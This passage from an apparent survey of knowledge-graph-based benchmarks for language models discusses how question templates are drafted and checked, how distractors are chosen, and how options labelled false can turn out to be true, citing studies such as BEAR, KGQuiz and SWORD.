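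Most of the other faults seem to do little harm in a multiple-choice test. The researchers ran several measures of knowledge on 32 of the faulty sentences and on the corrected versions, then compared the results using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.92 for the measure that compares the right answer with wrong ones, but only 0.63 for a measure that uses the right answer's probability alone, and 0.58 when another language model marked the text that the tested model wrote. The comparison between options probably changes so little because a clumsy sentence lowers the probability of every option by a similar amount.

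That reasoning fails when the fault affects some options more than others. BEAR has a template that puts "the" before the name of a university. Two of the errors that Wiland and colleagues list for Llama-2-13B involve it:

| Subject | Model's choice | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Trent Jr. | the University of Washington (79%) | the Duke University (8%) |
| William Thomas Blanford | the University of Oxford (65%) | the Imperial College London (0.03%) |

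In both cases, the template makes a grammatical sentence with the wrong answer but not with the right one. The model may have lacked information about where the two men studied, but the template also favored the wrong answer. The same may have happened with the Welsh mountain Elidir Fawr, which the model placed in "the Massif Central" (22%) instead of "the Snowdonia" (20%). The gap is small enough that the incorrect "the" before "Snowdonia" could have caused the error.

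Test makers can prevent this by storing any article with the name, as in "the University of Oxford" and "Duke University", and leaving it out of the template. A question such as "At which university did [X] study?" also works, because the options don't have to complete a sentence.

### Why five random pairs are too few

BEAR's grammar check did not remove the university template, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose that a template goes wrong for a share *q* of its triples. The chance that *n* random triples all look fine is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With five triples, the results are:

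| Share of triples that go wrong | Chance that five random triples miss the fault | Triples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

Checking five triples per template is enough to catch a template that is wrong half the time, but it will usually miss one that is wrong a tenth of the time. Both estimates assume that the checker notices every fault in those five.

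Checking 29 triples per template takes little effort if a model reads them. A person can learn more from a few triples chosen to test known weaknesses than from random ones, most of which don't test any. For "employer", these might include a dead person, a living one, a company whose name takes "the", a university and a government department. For "author", they might include a poem, a play and a work with a very long title.

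The selector still has to read each template for meaning, because a grammar check can't do this, however many triples it covers. "What is the main city of Australia?" is grammatical, but it is the wrong question for a triple about the country's capital. Wiland and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check only linguistic correctness, so a template with the wrong meaning would pass.

### Rules instead of drafts

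Some researchers skip the drafting and have a program build the questions from grammatical rules. Wang describes the rules used in HalluHunter's earlier version. The program first checks whether the relation's name is a noun or a verb, which determines the word order and the auxiliary verb. It then uses the object's type to choose between "who", "where" and "what". For (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), "capital" is a noun, so the pattern is "What is the [relation] of [subject]?" and the result is "What is the capital of USA?" The meaning is right, but the question lacks "the" before "USA", which the rules cannot supply.

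HalluHunter's developers tested this choice by comparing questions made by rules with questions made by ChatGPT, using a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* reports that three annotators read 200 questions ChatGPT had made from triples and found that 26 (13%) did not meet expectations. Of the questions made by rules, 98.5% kept the intended meaning, though some had grammatical errors.

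The trial was hardly a fair test of model drafting. The developers did not refine the prompt, which gave ChatGPT a single triple, two worked examples and no definition of the relation, whereas BEAR's prompt gave GPT-4 a definition and six pairs. The two results were also measured differently, since the annotators could fault ChatGPT for ignoring its instructions, while the figure for the rules covers only meaning. Nobody selected among ChatGPT's drafts, a step that should catch most of the 26. The trial does show that drafts from a model of that time were too unreliable to use without selection.

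The rules still produced some ungrammatical questions. The developers first tried to remove these with a grammar checker, but it discarded about half of all the questions, including many good ones. They then had ChatGPT rewrite the questions, which corrected all 48 that had grammatical errors, and they adopted that method.

The developers chose rules partly to avoid the cost and bias of having a model write the questions, so having a model reword them gives up some of that benefit. They found that the rewritten questions were more varied, which makes them more natural to read. But if two questions about capitals are worded differently, a difference in the replies may come from the wording. The 98.5% figure describes the questions before rewriting, so it does not show how many kept their meaning afterwards.

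### Refining a rule-made template once

Nayab and colleagues keep the questions uniform by applying the model to templates. Their program groups the triples by relation, finds the most common type of object in each group and uses rules to build one question template per group. It fills the template with a sample subject, has a language model improve the resulting question, and then replaces the subject's name with a blank again. One call to the model therefore improves every question about that relation.

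They tested the method on three knowledge graphs, the largest with about 367,000 triples and 345 relations. Before refinement, 80–90% of the sampled questions were correct, and most of the faults were in punctuation, capitalization or spacing. After refinement, nearly all were correct. Model size made almost no difference, with a model of half a billion parameters doing as well as one of 70 billion.

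These results come from a jury of three language models, which voted on one question per relation. The jury's instructions concern grammar, syntax and formatting, along with whether the question includes the subject and the relation and leaves out the object. They do not ask whether the question has one answer or whether the template suits other subjects. Some of the refined questions that the paper prints would fail on those points:

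- "What is the track of Stephen Melton?" became a question about a "musical composition or track written or performed by" him. The relation links artists to their tracks, so adding "written" lets in songs that he wrote for others.
- "What is the game published by United States of America?" became "Which video game is published by the United States of America?" The model supplied the missing article but left the odd claim that a country publishes video games, which came from the graph.

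Nayab and colleagues say that refinement leaves the meaning unchanged, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that the model sometimes adds attributes of the sample subject, such as "the book" in the Durkheim question. This risk arises because the prompt includes only one subject. Including several subjects of different kinds would make it clearer which words belong in the template.

### A fresh question for every triple

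The remaining option is to have a model write each question separately. It can then choose "works" for a living person and "worked" for a dead one, and put "the" only before names that take it. This would remove most of the faults found in the 77-sentence audit.

For the graph with 367,000 triples, Nayab and colleagues estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 160 hours to write every question, compared with about nine minutes to refine all the templates. Faster models reduce this difference, but people can still check only a sample of so many questions.

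When a model writes each question separately, it can also make different errors in different questions. Nayab and colleagues had the model write questions directly from triples, and one question asked where a basketball game took place "in terms of time event locations", because the relation's label in the graph was "time.event.locations". Another asked about games "published by the publisher of the United States of America". A person selecting templates would have quickly rejected either wording. Among hundreds of thousands of separate questions, such errors are hard to find, and correcting one leaves the others in place.

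| Method | Use of a language model | Uniformity | Checking by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drafts, person selects | a few calls per relation | high | every template |
| Rules only | none | high, but often clumsy | the rules and a sample from each relation |
| Rules, then a rewrite of each question | one call per triple | lower | a sample of questions |
| Rules, then one refinement | one call per relation | high | every template |
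| Fresh question per triple | one call per triple | low | a sample of questions |

Drafting templates with a language model and selecting them by hand is the best choice for a test of a few dozen relations. Reading the drafts takes an hour or two, and every item uses wording that a person has approved. For a thousand relations or more, it is more practical to refine templates made by rules and have people check the relations that supply the most items.

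### The untested value of human selection

None of these studies measured how much selecting templates by hand improves a test. Wiland and colleagues did not compare the templates they chose with the drafts they rejected. HalluHunter's trial compared rules with unselected drafts, and Nayab and colleagues compared templates before and after a model refined them.

The closest evidence is the comparison of 32 faulty sentences with versions corrected by hand, where the corrections hardly changed the results of the measure based on wrong answers. If that holds more widely, correcting grammar by hand does little to improve a multiple-choice test, except where the fault affects some options more than others. The benefit of manual checking would then have to come from catching templates with the wrong meaning, direction or level of detail. People miss some of these too. For example, "governmental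 seat" was selected even though two other drafts were better.

Test makers could run an experiment to check whether selecting templates by hand improves the questions. It would take little extra work, because selection already produces a group of accepted templates and a group of rejected ones. They could fill both groups with the same triples and run the same models on the resulting questions. Reviewers who did not know which templates had been rejected could then count the questions with a disputable answer key. If both groups had similar counts and similar model scores, test makers could skip reading the drafts and spend the time checking the facts and the distractors.

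## Choosing the wrong answers

Once a question has its wording and its key, the distractors largely determine how hard it is. "What is the capital of Uganda?" takes no knowledge of Uganda if the other options are an actor, a lake and a video game, but it takes a good deal if they are Entebbe, Nairobi and Kigali. Test makers have seven main ways to find distractors, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

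| Source of the distractors | Examples for Uganda's capital | What is enough to pick Kampala |
|---|---|---|
| Any entity in the graph | Leonard Nimoy, Lake Geneva, *Minecraft* | Kampala is a city |
| Any entity of the key's type | Osaka, Lyon, Milwaukee | Kampala is a capital |
| Other objects of the same relation | Thimphu, Buenos Aires, Bandar Seri Begawan | Kampala is in Africa |
| Near neighbours in the graph | Jinja, Nairobi, Kigali | Kampala is Uganda's main city |
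| Formerly true answers | Entebbe, the colonial seat of government | Kampala is the seat of government now |
| The wrong answers that the tested model finds likeliest | different for each model | the model prefers Kampala to every other city |
| Answers that a language model writes | Mbarara, Entebbe, Nairobi | depends on the instructions |

A correct answer is weaker evidence of knowledge when the distractors are easy to rule out. If the options for Uganda's capital are Kampala, Osaka, Lyon and Milwaukee, a model that knows only that Kampala is a capital will get the item right.

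### Three conditions on a distractor

Ammar Khodja and colleagues give an exact definition. For a fact with subject *s*, relation *r* and object *o*, another entity can be a distractor if it meets three conditions:

1. The graph does not contain the corrupted triple that has this entity in place of *o*.
2. The entity has at least one type in common with *o*.
3. The entity has no name in common with *o*.

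The condition on the graph relies on the closed-world assumption that the graph contains every true fact. The researchers write that they assume this "for simplicity."

The type condition counts only the types that Wikidata states directly for an entity. If broader types counted too, any two entities would match, because both have the type "entity". The condition also keeps some true answers from being used as distractors. Hawaii is a state and Honolulu is a city, so Hawaii can't be a distractor for Honolulu, even if the graph gives only Honolulu as Obama's birthplace.

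The condition on names prevents two options from looking the same. For example, Paris, Texas, is a city that is not the capital of France, but it would be useless as a distractor because both it and the correct answer would appear as "Paris".

### Distractors from anywhere in the graph

The easiest method is to reuse answers from other questions. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes how researchers did this to turn open questions into multiple-choice ones. They suspected that models might reject such options as irrelevant, even without having learned the right answer, so for some of their question sets they also had a Llama model write more plausible wrong answers.

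Bai, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *KGQuiz*, compared four ways of replacing the object of a true triple:

- Random: any entity with no link to the subject.
- Semantic similarity: out of several random entities, the one whose name is closest in meaning to the key, as measured by a language model.
- Relation sharing: any entity that appears in another triple with the same relation.
- Network proximity: any entity with a link to the subject.

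Bai and colleagues used each method to make true-or-false questions from YAGO and gave these to two OpenAI models of the time. Random replacements were the easiest for the models to reject, followed by semantic similarity, relation sharing and network proximity. They chose semantic similarity for the rest of their test, as a middle level of difficulty.

Network proximity ignores types, so it is surprising that it produced the hardest wrong answers. For a question about Uganda's capital, it could produce Lake Victoria or Swahili. A model may accept "The capital of Uganda is Lake Victoria" because it associates the two names and has no better answer to compare. A multiple-choice question would also list Kampala, so the order of difficulty could be different.

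### Neighbours of the key

Choosing distractors by their closeness to the key is older than language models. *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, a survey by Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues (2024), traces the use of WordNet for this purpose back to 2003. It also describes a 2017 method for biology questions, which picks concepts that share some properties with the key but differ from it in at least one important relationship.

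Şakiroğlu, Güvenir and Kaya (2026), in *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs*, find wrong answers by searching outward from the correct one. Their program looks at entities one link away, then two, and so on up to five, and keeps those of the same type as the correct answer. From Kampala, the search could reach Entebbe in two links (through Uganda) and Nairobi in three (through Uganda and Kenya). The program drops a question if it can't find enough wrong answers, which left 156 questions of a planned 160. About 38 people answered each question, and on average 34% of them got it wrong.

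Distance in a graph is a crude measure of similarity. Uganda and Bhutan both belong to the United Nations, so in a graph that records membership, their capitals, Kampala and Thimphu, are only four links apart. Kampala and Nairobi are three links apart. Limiting the search to the closest entities avoids most of these shortcuts, but it requires a graph with many entities of the right type.

Seyler and colleagues used the question itself to find distractors. Their quiz questions combine several facts, as in "This president from Illinois won a Grammy," and the program drops one or more of these to get a looser question with several answers. The extra answers become candidate distractors if there are no more than ten. This suits questions with several clues. A question about Uganda's capital has only one clue, the country, and dropping it makes every capital in the world an answer.

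They also estimated how much each distractor adds to a question's difficulty. Their classifier gives the probability that a question would be easy if a particular entity were its answer. They define a distractor's confusability as:

> 1 − |P(easy, with the key as the answer) − P(easy, with the distractor as the answer)|

If the probability is 0.8 for the key and 0.7 for the distractor, the confusability is 0.9. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the confusability is 0.4. A multiple-choice question has the same confusability as its most confusable distractor, and any question above 0.5 counts as hard, even if it would be easy without options.

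To check the formula, they generated 10,000 questions with two distractors each and kept the 400 whose distractors differed most in confusability. Crowd workers then judged which distractor was more confusing, and the majority agreed with the formula 76% of the time. Agreement would probably be lower for ordinary questions, whose distractors differ less. The formula also relies on a weak classifier, which distinguished easy questions from hard ones only 66.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The classifier's most useful feature was how famous the entities are, so the formula may mostly measure whether the distractor is about as famous as the correct answer.

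### Comparing the key with its rivals

Ammar Khodja and colleagues based a measure of knowledge on distractors. They count a fact as known if the model scores the correct answer as more plausible than the distractors for completing a sentence such as "The capital of Uganda is ___".

An entity can have several names, so they add up the probabilities of all of them. The plausibility of an object *o* after an incomplete sentence *c* is:

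> Pl(*o* | *c*) = the sum, over every name of *o*, of Pr(that name, followed by the end of the sentence | *c*)

Requiring the sentence to end after the name keeps the probability of "New York" from including the probability of longer answers that begin with it, such as "New York Times".

The model then gets one point for each distractor that is less plausible than the key. The score Min@*n* is 1 if the model gets all *n* points and 0 otherwise, while Avg@*n* is the share of the *n* points it gets. If there are several phrasings, the final score is the average over them.

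Suppose that a model gives these plausibilities (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | First phrasing | Second phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala (key) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Entebbe | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Nairobi | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Kigali | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With the first phrasing, Kampala scores lower than Entebbe, so Min@3 is 0 and Avg@3 is 2/3. With the second, both are 1. The final scores are 0.5 for Min@3 and 0.83 for Avg@3.

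For a single phrasing, Min@3 equals the score on an item with four options. A model with random preferences would average 0.25 on Min@3 but 0.5 on Avg@3, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

### Four ways to find the rivals

Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the distractors:

- Random distractors are any entities that meet the three conditions.
- Semantic distractors are the entities most similar to the key in the graph. The program describes each entity by its relations and the entities it links to, gives rare features more weight than common ones, and compares the descriptions.
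- Temporal and semantic distractors put formerly true answers first and fill the remaining places with semantic ones.
- Model-specific distractors are the wrong answers that the tested model itself finds likeliest. Calculating the plausibility of every candidate would take too long, so the program has the model complete the sentence while allowing only the names of valid candidates and the key. It keeps the *n* likeliest completions that it finds.

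The researchers print examples for the president of the United States, with Donald Trump as the key:

| Method | Some of the distractors |
|---|---|
| Random | Hugo Heermann, Joseph Siffert, Lucien Carr |
| Semantic | Barron Trump, Ivanka Trump, Joe Biden |
| Temporal and semantic | Barack Obama, George W. Bush, Bill Clinton |
| Model-specific (for Pythia-12B) | Barack Obama, John F. Kennedy, Kim Jong-un, Michael Phelps |

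The semantic list is mostly Trump's relatives, who resemble the correct answer in the graph but are implausible answers to the question. Former presidents are much better distractors. The model-specific list includes a swimmer, whom few people would find tempting, so distractors that are hard for a model are not always hard for a person.

The tests used 1,000 Wikidata facts and Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023. Semantic distractors were clearly harder than random ones, and model-specific distractors were the hardest. The model chose the first model-specific distractor over the key about 60% of the time. As the number of distractors rose to 100, Min@*n* levelled off near 0.35, so the model chose the key over every distractor for about a third of the facts.

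With a perfect search, Min@*n* would not fall as *n* grows, because a right answer that beats the likeliest wrong one also beats the others. The fall from about 0.40 to 0.35 therefore suggests that the program sometimes missed the likeliest wrong answer when it kept only a few. Model-specific distractors also turn the item into something close to an open question, which tests whether the model ranks the right answer above every other entity of its type. LAMA tested much the same thing for single-word answers. The newer measure accepts names of any length and excludes other answers that the graph lists as true.

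Adding formerly true answers made no visible difference on these 1,000 facts, because only about 1% of Wikidata's facts have any. On another 1,000 facts that each had at least one, adding them lowered Min@1 by 0.17 compared with semantic distractors alone. Former answers are therefore worth using for facts that change, such as who holds an office or belongs to a team. For Uganda's capital, the method would find Entebbe only if the graph recorded it as a former capital.

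### Agreement with people

Harder distractors don't necessarily make a better measure. To see whether they do, Ammar Khodja and colleagues used the human judgements of GPT-2 XL's knowledge of 210 facts. One group of people had prompted the model until it gave a reply of the right type, and another group had marked the replies. The researchers compared these ratings with each measure using Kendall's tau:

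| Measure | Agreement with human ratings (tau) |
|---|---|
| Random distractors | 0.225 |
| Temporal and semantic distractors | 0.242 |
| Probability of the key alone | 0.262 |
| Model-specific distractors | 0.282 |
| GPT-3.5 marking the model's written replies | 0.293 |

Agreement rises with the difficulty of the distractors, but all the values are low and close together. Each is an average over three parts of the data, with standard deviations between the parts of 0.02 to 0.05. The data therefore can't establish that using model-specific distractors is better than using the key's probability alone. The people who marked the replies agreed only moderately with each other, which also limits the agreement any measure could reach.

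A stronger argument for using distractors is that they make the measurement more resistant to bad phrasing (a tau of 0.92, against 0.63 for the key's probability alone). But this result is reported only for model-specific distractors, so fixed distractors may not help as much.

Fewer distractors are also needed when they are good. Agreement with people was close to its best with about 15 model-specific distractors, compared with about 110 chosen by the semantic method and about 130 chosen at random. A printed question has room for only three or four, so it can't make up for weak distractors by adding more.

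### One test for all models or one for each

Model-specific distractors are the hardest, but they give each model a different test. One model might get a question with Kampala and Entebbe as options, and another might get the same question with Kampala and Nairobi. If the second model scores higher, it may be better at recalling facts about Uganda, or its options may have been easier to tell apart. Random and semantic distractors are the same for every model, so test makers can compare models item by item.

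Ammar Khodja and colleagues used model-specific distractors to compare Pythia models of different sizes. Larger models scored higher, but the gains were small. The researchers extended the trend and calculated that a model would need 2 × 10¹⁹ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 90% on Avg@20. The Pythia models differ in size but all learned from the same amount of text, so this figure is not a forecast for language models in general. The gains may also look small because the distractors change with the model. A larger model's 20 most likely wrong answers are probably more sensible than a smaller one's, which makes them harder to beat.

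The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and control over what it writes next, which companies don't always offer for their models.

Test makers could compromise by collecting the wrong answers that several models are most likely to give, then using the same selection for every model tested. The test would then be unusually hard for the models that supplied the distractors, because it would target their mistakes. Taking the distractors from models outside the comparison would be fairer.

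### Distractors that a language model writes

A language model can also write distractors for everyone to use. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these distractors can change a score. The paper tests whether a model that learned facts from English text can recall them in Persian. Its test covers 500 facts on 20 relations, and each fact has a key and four distractors.

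They made two versions of the options. In the random version, the distractors are objects of the same relation, drawn by chance. For the hard version, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the distractors, following separate rules for each relation:

- For a capital, it was to use the country's largest other cities, the capitals of neighbouring countries, cities with a similar spelling and cities that people often mistake for the capital. For Uganda, that could mean Mbarara, Nairobi, Kamuli and Entebbe.
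- For a birthplace, it was to use places where the person grew up or became famous and places that people wrongly believe to be the birthplace. For Obama, that could mean Jakarta and Chicago.

A native Persian speaker then checked that each distractor was wrong and close enough to the key to be a challenge.

Oji and colleagues tested several small models of 572 million parameters. One had learned from English text and code only. Another had gone on to learn from Persian text, after the researchers had removed every sentence that named a subject in the test. Blind guessing would score 20%:

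| Model and language of the test | Random distractors | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|
| English-only model, in English | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| English-only model, in Persian | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| English and Persian model, in English | 67.4% | 51.6% |
| English and Persian model, in Persian | 42.4% | 32.4% |

The facts and the models are the same in both columns, so the options alone account for differences of 5 to 16 points. The English-only model scored 31.4% in Persian with random distractors despite having no training in the language, so some of the options must have been guessable without the facts. Hard distractors removed about half of its advantage over chance.

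The choice of distractors changed one of the study's conclusions. The comparison covers facts that the English and Persian model got right in English. With hard distractors, it also got 41.5% of the general facts right in Persian, but only 25.0% of those about Iran and the Persian-speaking world. With random distractors, the figures were 48.7% and 55.2%, which reversed the order. Oji and colleagues explain that a Persian name suggests an Iranian city, and a random set of cities rarely includes a second Iranian city. The figures for Iran and the Persian-speaking world are uncertain because, judging from the percentages, they are based on only about 24 facts with hard distractors and 58 with random ones.

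Each fact had five phrasings in each language. Oji and colleagues say in one place that accuracy varied by at most 5.2 points across phrasings, but their detailed results show that this figure is the largest standard deviation. The best and worst phrasings for the model with that figure must then have been at least nine points apart. Wording can therefore matter about as much as the choice of distractors, although averaging over five phrasings reduces its effect.

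A language model may write wrong answers that lack variety. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that wrong answers from different language models resemble one another but are generally unlike those that people write. Switching to another model may therefore add little variety.

A knowledge graph can give the writer more material. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, replaced the wrong options in six sets of medical questions. Their program works in four steps:

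1. It finds the diseases, drugs, symptoms and other medical terms in the question and its answer, and matches them to entities in PrimeKG, a medical graph with about four million links.
2. It starts from the question's entities and moves from link to link, choosing at each step the neighbours closest in meaning to the question and answer together.
3. It leaves out the entities that belong to the correct answer, so each path ends somewhere else.
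4. It gives the paths to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, which uses them as ideas for distractors.

With the original options, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 67.0% over the six sets. Its score fell to 59.0% with distractors it had written without the graph, and to 56.9% with those it had written using the graph. Five other models lost 10 to 12 points with the graph-guided distractors, about as much as DeepSeek-V3. A fixed set of distractors can therefore make questions harder for several models at once, and writing them gave DeepSeek-V3 no clear advantage.

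Using the graph to write distractors did not always make the questions harder. On MedQA, which consists of questions from US medical licensing exams, five of the six models scored lower with distractors written without the graph. On MedXpert, the hardest of the six sets, every model scored lowest with the original options. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 21.7% with the original options and 30.1% with the graph-guided ones.

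### Close to the key, close to the truth

The more closely a distractor resembles the correct answer, the more likely it is to be correct too. Other correct answers also have the features that make a distractor tempting, such as the right type, the right region and a strong association with the subject.

Suppose a question asks which country borders Germany, the key is Poland, and the graph omits the Czech Republic from Germany's nine neighbours. About 186 of the world's roughly 195 countries would then seem to be valid distractors, including the Czech Republic, which is a correct answer. Three random distractors would include it about 1.6% of the time, but a method that looks for countries similar to Poland and close to Germany would probably choose it first.

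Model-specific distractors carry the same risk. If a model has learned a true answer that is missing from the graph, it will probably rate that answer as plausible, so the program will choose it as a distractor. The model is then marked wrong for choosing a correct answer. This may have happened in some of the 60% of cases in which Pythia-6.9B chose the first distractor, but Ammar Khodja and colleagues assumed that the graph was complete and did not count such cases.

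A distractor can also become true over time. Joe Biden appears among the semantic distractors for the president of the United States, and the researchers' copy of Wikidata dates from 4 January 2021, 16 days before he took office.

Two of KGQuiz's methods, relation sharing and network proximity, do not exclude other true answers as Bai and colleagues define them. For a question about which country borders Germany, both could pick Austria as a wrong answer, although it does border Germany. Bai and colleagues checked 20 replacements from each method by hand and found them all false. But a method that produces a true answer 10% of the time would still pass a check of 20 about one time in eight, so the questions made with network proximity could be difficult partly because some replacements were true.

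Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *KNIGHT*, measured both difficulty and ambiguity. They had GPT-4o-mini write questions on history, biology and mathematics from Wikipedia passages, with and without a knowledge graph of the topic. A small Llama model then answered the questions, and experts looked for ones that did not have exactly one correct answer:

| Version | Llama's accuracy | Questions without exactly one correct answer |
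|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 98–100% | 30 of 600 |
| Passages and graph | 69–89% | 36 of 600 |
| Passages, graph and filter | 66–87% | 12 of 600 |

The graph made the questions much harder and slightly more ambiguous, although the increase in ambiguity from 30 to 36 could be chance. It also changed the questions as well as the distractors, so the experiment can't show how much of either effect came from closer distractors. Filtering the finished questions with GPT-4o-mini removed most of the ambiguous ones without making the test easier.

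Yang and colleagues report no such check by medical experts. They told DeepSeek-V3 to avoid any option that could be "correct or partially correct", but they did not measure how often it succeeded. In medicine, a second treatment or diagnosis is often defensible, so part of the 10-point drop could come from distractors that a doctor would accept.

Test makers can look for distractors that are difficult but not too close to the truth. In *Proof2Hybrid* (2025), language models wrote distractors for mathematics questions, and some turned out to be correct. The paper describes a filter in which several models judge each distractor repeatedly. The filter keeps a distractor only if the models judge it wrong more than half the time and right at least twice. This removes distractors that are too easy, as well as those that may be correct.

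Oji and colleagues instead varied the difficulty of the wrong answers by relation. For a country's capital, they asked for distractors that are easy to confuse with the right answer, because a country normally has only one capital. A person's field of work can have several true answers, so they told Claude to leave out any field that might apply and to accept easy distractors where necessary.

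## When an option marked false is true

Test makers usually create a distractor by changing part of a true triple, but the new triple may also be true. For example, replacing Poland with Austria in (Germany, shares a border with, Poland) gives another true triple, so a model that chooses Austria is marked wrong for a correct answer.

### Six causes

A corrupted triple can be true for six main reasons:

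| Cause | Question and key | Distractor that is also correct |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing from the graph | Which of these people won the Dijkstra Prize? (a listed winner) | A winner whom the graph does not list |
| The relation has several objects | Which of these countries borders Germany? (Poland) | Austria |
| Two names mean one thing | Which of these countries borders Germany? (Poland) | Czechia, if the graph has only the name "Czech Republic" |
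| The option is true at another level of detail | Where was Barack Obama born? (Hawaii) | Honolulu |
| The option is true at another date | Which of these actors has won an Oscar? (a winner before 2016) | Leonardo DiCaprio, who won in 2016 |
| The template is looser than the relation | In which city does the government of the Netherlands sit? (Amsterdam, from the relation "capital") | The Hague |

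Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues report in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) that DBpedia had only 6 of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize, an award for research on distributed computing. The other 29 would have looked like people who never won it. Even facts that hold for everyone can be missing. In 2016, Wikidata recorded a father for only 2% of the people in it.

Even with a complete graph, test makers can mark a true option false if they look at only one of a relation's several objects. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, built a test of 28,108 Wikidata facts to measure how well small models remember what they read in training. Its six relations include colour, material and industry. When a subject had several objects, the researchers kept one at random "to prevent ambiguity", and GPT-4 then wrote three distractors of similar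 style and length. The dropped objects were still true, so GPT-4 could have used one as a distractor. One of the paper's examples asks for the material of "the bottle", with glass as the key. Plastic would be a natural distractor, but it would also be correct. The researchers describe no check that the distractors are false. They could easily have prevented some errors by giving GPT-4 the dropped objects as answers to avoid.

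DiCaprio's Oscar is an example from the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* by Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023). A test built in 2015 could safely have used DiCaprio as a distractor.

For some relations, it is unclear which answers are true. Galárraga and colleagues give the example of official languages. Some languages are official only in part of a country, as in India, and others are dominant without any legal status, as English was in the United States when they wrote. An executive order made English the official language of the United States in March 2025, so "English" has changed from a debatable distractor to a correct answer.

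### What a graph lookup finds

The usual safeguard is to look up each corrupted triple in the graph and reject it only if the graph contains it. This is enough if the graph is complete, as Ammar Khodja and colleagues assume. In an incomplete graph, the result depends on the cause of the error:

| Cause | The lookup finds the error if | The lookup misses the error if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | never | always |
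| Several objects | the graph lists the other object | the graph lacks it |
| Two names | both names belong to one entity and the program compares entity codes | the program compares spellings, or the graph has two entities for one thing |
| Level of detail | the graph lists the answer at both levels | the graph lists it at only one |
| Another date | the graph keeps former answers | the copy leaves out former answers, or the option becomes true later |
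| Looser template | never | always, because the lookup tests the relation and not the wording |

Even checking options by their entity codes can leave a true option marked false. Wikidata has separate entries for the Netherlands and the Kingdom of the Netherlands, which also includes islands in the Caribbean. If the graph lists only one of them as Germany's neighbour, the lookup will accept the other as a false option.

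For Germany's neighbours, the lookup still removes most of the errors. Take the earlier case in which the key is Poland and the graph omits only the Czech Republic. If a program draws three distractors at random, the chance that at least one of them borders Germany is:

| Source of the distractors | Without a lookup | With a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| The world's roughly 195 countries | 12% | 1.6% |
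| Europe's roughly 45 countries | 47% | 8% |

The lookup cuts the risk by more than 80% in both rows. European countries are the more tempting distractors, but about one in twelve items that use them still has a second right answer after the lookup.

The lookup should also use the full Wikidata graph, because a "truthy" copy or the sample of facts chosen for the test may leave out true answers.

### SWORD: 2,000 false triples from a lookup

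Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, relied on the lookup alone. Their test, from September 2026, asks models to judge single statements as true or false, but it makes the false ones in the same way as distractors. They built it in five steps:

1. They took a copy of Wikidata from September 2024, with about 788 million triples. They kept the 2,119,631 whose subject, relation and object all have names in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese.
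2. They drew 500 of these triples at random and distorted each one in four ways.
3. If Wikidata contained a distorted triple, the program drew a replacement, and it repeated this until the triple was absent.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote each triple as a sentence in all eight languages. This gave 20,000 statements, of which 16,000 were marked false.
5. Five models judged every statement. "Unsure" counted as an error.

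Two of the distortions replace the subject or the object with a random entity, which could give Lake Geneva as the capital of Uganda. The other two are "property-based" and meant to be more plausible. The paper defines the property-based object swap as replacing the object with one "sharing property P with same S", where P is the relation and S is the subject. Read literally, this describes a true triple. If the subject is Germany and the relation is "shares a border with", the new object is another of Germany's neighbours. The definition of the subject swap has the same fault, since the new subject must have the same relation to the same object.

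The literal reading can't be right, because the lookup would reject every triple that fits it. The results also count against it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 accepted 85.4% of the true statements in German but rejected 55.6% of those with a property-based subject swap. If the swapped statements had been true, it should have rejected about 15% of them. The researchers probably meant an entity that has the same relation to something else, though the paper leaves this unclear. Under that reading, a statement about Uganda's capital could name Nairobi, which is the capital of Kenya.

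Park and colleagues describe redrawing as "guaranteeing that all shuffled triples are labeled False," but a statement with that label can still be true. If Wikidata omits one of Germany's neighbours, that country would be accepted as a false option, and so would Hawaii as Obama's birthplace if Wikidata gives only Honolulu. Requiring names in eight languages probably lowers the risk, since it favours well-known entities with fuller entries. The property-based swaps raise it, as close distractors generally do.

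The researchers don't report having anyone check that the statements are false, and they present the lack of manual work as an advantage. If someone had checked only 300 randomly chosen swaps and found none true, the share of true swaps would very likely be below 1%.

#### Plausible falsehoods and random ones

Each model's scores allow 16 comparisons between plausible and random swaps, one for subjects and one for objects in each of the eight languages. Over the five models, that makes 80. In 59 of them, the model did at least as well on the plausible falsehoods as on the random ones:

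| Model | Comparisons in which plausible swaps were no harder |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 16 |
| Mistral Nemo | 8 of 16 |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B together | 21 of 32 |

Mislabelling does not explain why models score higher on plausible swaps than on random ones. Plausible swaps are more likely to be true by accident, and a model that recognises a true one loses a mark for saying so. Correcting the labels would therefore probably raise scores on plausible swaps more than on random ones, which would widen the gap.

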